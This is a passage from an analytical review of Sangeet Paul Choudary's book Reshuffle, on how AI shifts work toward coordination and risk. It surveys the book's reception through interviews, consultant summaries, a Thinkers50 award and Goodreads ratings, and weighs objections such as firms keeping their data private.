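Their legal dispute suggests how much such a network is worth. CollisionWeek's *Tractable Alleges CCC Violates Antitrust Laws in Court Filing* (2024) reports Tractable's allegation that CCC uses an 85% share of the claims processed with estimating software to limit customers' choice and raise prices. Tractable is not a neutral source, since it made the allegation in a counterclaim after CCC sued it in 2018. But if the allegation is right, being able to read photographs without a common standard has not been enough to end CCC's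 dominance of the market.

MrBeast's burger chain had the opposite problem. His audience supplied the demand, but nobody controlled the product. The cooks worked in other companies' kitchens, and customers blamed MrBeast for bad burgers. In 2023 he sued his business partner over the food's quality. In the book's terms, he was selling a solution but had organised it like a set of tools.

### What if AI takes over risk and coordination too?

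Choudary warned CXOTalk's viewers against looking for tasks that AI can't do, saying that people who do this wrongly assume that AI won't improve and that the system around them won't change. Yet in the same interview he predicted good pay for people who spot new opportunities, because AI "cannot sense" them. His advice to move towards risk and coordination seems to have the same weakness, because he thinks coordination is what AI does best.

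AI can already replace some of the coordination between colleagues. In a 2024 experiment, 776 Procter & Gamble employees worked on product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Karim Lakhani, a Harvard professor who worked on the study, told Microsoft that individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. Without AI, marketing staff working alone tended to propose marketing solutions, and researchers tended to propose technical ones. Combining these points of view had been one reason to have a team, but individuals with AI also produced balanced solutions, as the teams did.

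Risk is harder to hand over to AI. Choudary told Getting Smart that judgement includes accepting the consequences of a decision. An AI system has no savings or professional licence to lose, so a person or firm has to bear the loss, though not necessarily the worker who used to. If the law allowed it, a hospital could use AI to manage anaesthesia and insure itself against mistakes. The constraint would remain, but the hospital or its insurer would earn the money for resolving it. Firms with enough capital could therefore do well under the book's rule while most of their employees did badly.

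Choudary partly accepts this objection. He told CXOTalk that AI would shift a lot of income from labour to capital, and that governments would need new ways to tax and redistribute it. The OSVerse's host didn't raise the objection directly in 2026, but Choudary advised people there to assume that "everything you know is going to be taken away", and to keep making small bets and learning from them. That may help someone with savings and a reputation, but he admitted, "I don't have very good advice to give to people who are young."

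In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, companies may keep employing people to coordinate work for a long time after AI could do it. That would give workers and governments more time, but it would not create a new constraint for workers to move to. The delay would help people starting work now less than the board members Choudary described to The OSVerse, who are 65 or older and expect to serve another three years.

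## How was the book received?

Most people who have written about *Reshuffle* admire it, but few of them are independent critics. Most of the response consists of interviews with Choudary, summaries and endorsements, along with some short reviews by readers. A search of the web and the news turns up no review in a major newspaper or academic journal. The book is self-published, and newspapers seldom review such books, so the lack of reviews doesn't mean critics disliked it.

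### Interviews, summaries and endorsements

The interviews are useful for learning what Choudary thinks but less useful for judging the book, because podcast hosts usually invite authors to explain their books and seldom challenge their answers. In the BCG Henderson Institute's *Reshuffle with Sangeet Paul Choudary*, Adam Job, a senior director there, asks about jobs, coordination and how companies should plan for AI. The Futurists' *The AI Reshuffle* (2025) introduces Choudary as "the world's leading exponent of the platform economy". Choudary also co-hosted an online event about the book, which drew 290 people, according to its registration page.

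Several consultants published summaries. Shrinath V, in *The Real Shifts Happening with AI*, turned the book into a slideshow, and the editor, in a note above it, called the book essential reading for leaders. In a post from Digital Leadership Associates, a consultancy, the writer praised two of the book's metaphors while still reading it. Towson, in *4 GenAI Lessons from Choudary's Book Reshuffle*, was more careful. He agreed that most business dealings are too messy to standardise, but twice added "in theory" when describing how generative AI could coordinate them.

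Choudary tells companies that buying AI tools won't be enough and that they need to redesign how they work. This advice may be right, but it also gives consultants a reason to like the book, because companies often hire them to help with such redesigns.

Some of the warmest praise came from people who knew Choudary. A writer in The Digital Transformation People, whom Choudary had invited to proofread the book, called it brilliant. Howard Yu, a management professor at the Swiss business school IMD, recommended Choudary's newsletter to his own subscribers. Yu called the book "excellent" and Choudary's work clear and practical, but didn't discuss the book's argument.

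### Did the book win an award?

Choudary received a Thinkers50 award, but some pages describe *Reshuffle* itself as prize-winning. Firstsource's *Advisory board member*, a profile on the website of a company he advises, calls the book "Thinkers50 award-winning". Thinkers50 (2025) announced the award in London on 4 November 2025 without naming a book, and Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards* describes him only as "The Platform Thinker". Dartmouth says he received it for his work on platforms.

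It is unclear from the dates whether the new book helped. Thinkers50 stopped taking nominations on 30 June 2025, almost a month before the paperback came out, but it shortlisted some people that year for books that had not yet appeared. In its profile of Choudary, Thinkers50 describes *Reshuffle* at some length but says he is best known for his work on platforms. He was also on the shortlist for the same award in 2021, when Thinkers50 (2021) introduced him as an author of two books on platforms. The judges may well have liked *Reshuffle*, but the award is better evidence of Choudary's standing among management thinkers than of the book's quality.

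Thinkers50 (2026) chose ten "Best New Management Books" from those published after January 2025, and *Reshuffle* was not among them. This isn't much evidence against the book, because someone other than the author had to nominate it for it to be considered, and perhaps nobody nominated it.

### Ratings from readers

By March 2026, 160 people had rated the book on Goodreads, giving it an average of 4.5 stars. Of these, 99 gave it five stars, 47 gave it four, 10 gave it three, 3 gave it two and 1 gave it one.

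These ratings come from people who chose to read the book, and many who give up on a 460-page strategy book never rate it. Some reviewers already admired Choudary. The blogger behind Manuscrypts, who posted the same review on Goodreads, had looked forward to the book since seeing Choudary's excerpts and posts, and admitted to "a bias" in its favour. Nari Kannan had followed Choudary on LinkedIn and pre-ordered the book. Five of the 18 people who reviewed it on Goodreads had posted no more than three reviews there, so they may have come to the site mainly to recommend this book. The ratings show that people interested in Choudary's ideas generally liked the book, but they are not evidence of what a sceptical economist would think of it.

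### What readers liked

Tom Vander Ark, who hosts Getting Smart's education podcast and had worked with Choudary some years earlier, called *Reshuffle* the best explanation of the new economy. He particularly liked a chapter on the difference between using AI as a tool and using it as an engine, which means rebuilding a business around what AI can do.

TikTok is one of Choudary's examples of an engine. Facebook and Instagram originally filled a user's feed with posts from friends, so a new user had to find friends first. TikTok used AI to work out what people liked from what they watched, and its feed became interesting after a few swipes. Instagram and YouTube also used AI to improve their recommendations, but Choudary thinks they kept the old logic of social networking. The Manuscrypts blogger admired the same example because TikTok let people who make videos reach a large audience without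 building one first.

Vander Ark applied the distinction to schools. Many school leaders had bought collections of small AI apps, which he thought would make schools a little more efficient at best. He wanted them to also imagine what a school designed around AI would look like. Choudary agreed that they should do both, but warned them not to rely entirely on the apps.

Yet Vander Ark asked Choudary to explain coordination, the book's main idea, and said, "I haven't got my arms around that yet." He may have said this for his listeners' benefit, as hosts sometimes do. But if he meant it, a friendly and well-prepared reader had finished the book unsure of its thesis.

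Peter Fisk, who advises companies on strategy, praised Choudary for explaining what leaders like those at Richemont, the luxury group that owns Cartier, miss about AI. In *"Reshuffle" … How AI is rewiring the world's economic systems* (2025), Fisk describes his frustration when he worked with them. They were investing millions in AI but insisted that it would only make their existing business more efficient.

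A Goodreads reader called Patrick was gloomier about the same problem. He found the book insightful but suspected that people wouldn't take the time to rethink the systems they put AI into, which would make the AI less effective. The behavior of Richemont's leaders seems to support his suspicion. If most companies behave the same way, the economy may change more slowly than Choudary expects, even if he is right about what firms should do.

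Fisk's article also shows how little testing can go into an endorsement. He added many of his own examples to Choudary's, including Babylon Health, a British company that he said was reorganising healthcare around AI coordination. Babylon had collapsed in 2023, two years before he wrote.

The Manuscrypts blogger valued the book more for its frameworks, which readers can apply to their own work, and for including enough examples to show them how. Another reader's notes, for example, end with three questions for a company to ask before it writes an AI strategy: where coordination breaks down, where uncertainty holds up something valuable, and who controls the flow of decisions. A manager could use these questions in a meeting without having read the book.

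Renato Beninatto, who works in language services, found that the book suited his industry unusually well. He thought people in translation spent too much time debating whether AI would replace translators and should have been asking who would create value once AI could translate. For example, a translation agency might earn much less per page but charge a drug company for guaranteeing that the dosage instructions are correct in twenty languages. Beninatto also took some comfort from the chapters on lawyers, consultants and accountants, which persuaded him that translators were not uniquely vulnerable. He didn't say whether he had changed anything in his business because of the book.

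Other admirers found a more comforting message in the book than Choudary probably intended. Digital Leadership Associates advised people to concentrate on empathy, creativity and human connection, which it said machines can't replicate. The proofreader gave similar advice. Choudary has warned against looking for things AI can't do, but his example of the sommelier may have encouraged these readers. As the consultancy describes it in its post, a sommelier's customers pay for storytelling and trust as well as knowledge of wine.

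### Repetition and a missing index

The most common complaint was that the book repeats itself. Five of the 18 Goodreads reviewers mentioned repetition or length, but all five recommended the book or praised its ideas. Olatomiwa Bifarin found the book "a bit long-winded" but perhaps the best take on AI he had read. Another reader thought the repetition helped reinforce the important concepts. Ramki Sitaraman liked the repetition because Choudary returned to a handful of ideas in new contexts instead of hurrying through many. He recommended reading the book twice and doing exercises after each chapter.

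The Manuscrypts blogger thought some chapters felt like stacked blog posts, and that an editor could have cut the repetition and connected the ideas better. This is plausible, given that Choudary was publishing essays on the same themes while he finished the book. Newsletter essays have to explain their premise again for subscribers who missed earlier ones, which is unnecessary in a book. The blogger called the lack of an index "criminal", but liked the key takeaways at the end of each chapter.

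The bluntest reviewer on Goodreads found the content acceptable but the writing poor, as in most books of this kind. The reviewer reduced the book to three points: rebundling, looking for constraints instead of tasks, and AI mattering more for coordination than for automation. This is a fair summary of the method, but it leaves out the subtitle's question of who captures the gains, which is the part of the argument most likely to worry workers.

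### Evidence and power

Few readers questioned whether the argument was true. The main exception is the unsigned online summary, which is very favourable overall. Its writer thinks Choudary builds frameworks without testing them rigorously against labour-market data, and warns that anyone who wants "regression tables and controlled studies" will be frustrated. The writer also says Choudary sometimes passes over how hard his ideas would be for companies to put into practice, and mentions unnamed critics who found the writing repetitive and the diagrams weak. These critics may be some of the same readers.

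The summary's other criticism is that Choudary treats coordination as fairly neutral and says too little about the ethics of unequal power. The book has a lot about who gains and loses power, but explaining why Shein can set terms for its factories is different from asking whether those terms are fair, or what the factories and their workers could do about them. A strategist can answer the first question without considering the others, and the book is mainly for strategists. Despite his enthusiasm, Fisk worried that AI could put control in the hands of "a few algorithmic gatekeepers", and he wanted governments to design open and fair systems.

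The unsigned summary excuses these faults as typical of an ambitious book. That seems too generous about the lack of evidence, because an ambitious claim about the whole economy needs more testing than a modest one.

### How quickly will AI learn what firms know?

Kannan raised the most substantial objection on Goodreads, less than two weeks after publication. He called the book "unputdownable" but thought AI models might take longer than Choudary predicts to learn a firm's institutional memory, data and competitive advantages and make them available to others.

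His reason was that firms use AI models but don't want the companies that make them to have their data, and they make sure that nobody else can use a model trained on it. Kannan expected firms to rely more on smaller models, and he pointed out that OpenAI had released some open models only days before. A firm can run such a model on its own computers and keep its data there. Firms can now download considerably stronger models, which makes this easier.

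The objection matters because Choudary expects expertise to become cheap, but some expertise is harder for rivals to get. Suppose an insurer has learned over thirty years which small claims tend to turn into large ones. Any good AI model can give the insurer's rivals much of the insurance knowledge found in books and websites, but the pattern in the insurer's claims is recorded in its own files. If it keeps those files private, rivals can't get that knowledge simply by paying for a model, and the insurer may keep its advantage for many years.

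Choudary could reply that secrecy protects the firm better than it protects the people who work there. If the insurer trains a private model on its files, its experienced claims handlers may lose bargaining power, as the skilled advertising workers did, even if nothing leaks to a rival.

Knowledge can also lose its value without anyone copying it, as the typist's skill did. A rival insurer might use AI to settle small claims within hours, before most of them could grow. It would then have much less need to know which ones were risky.
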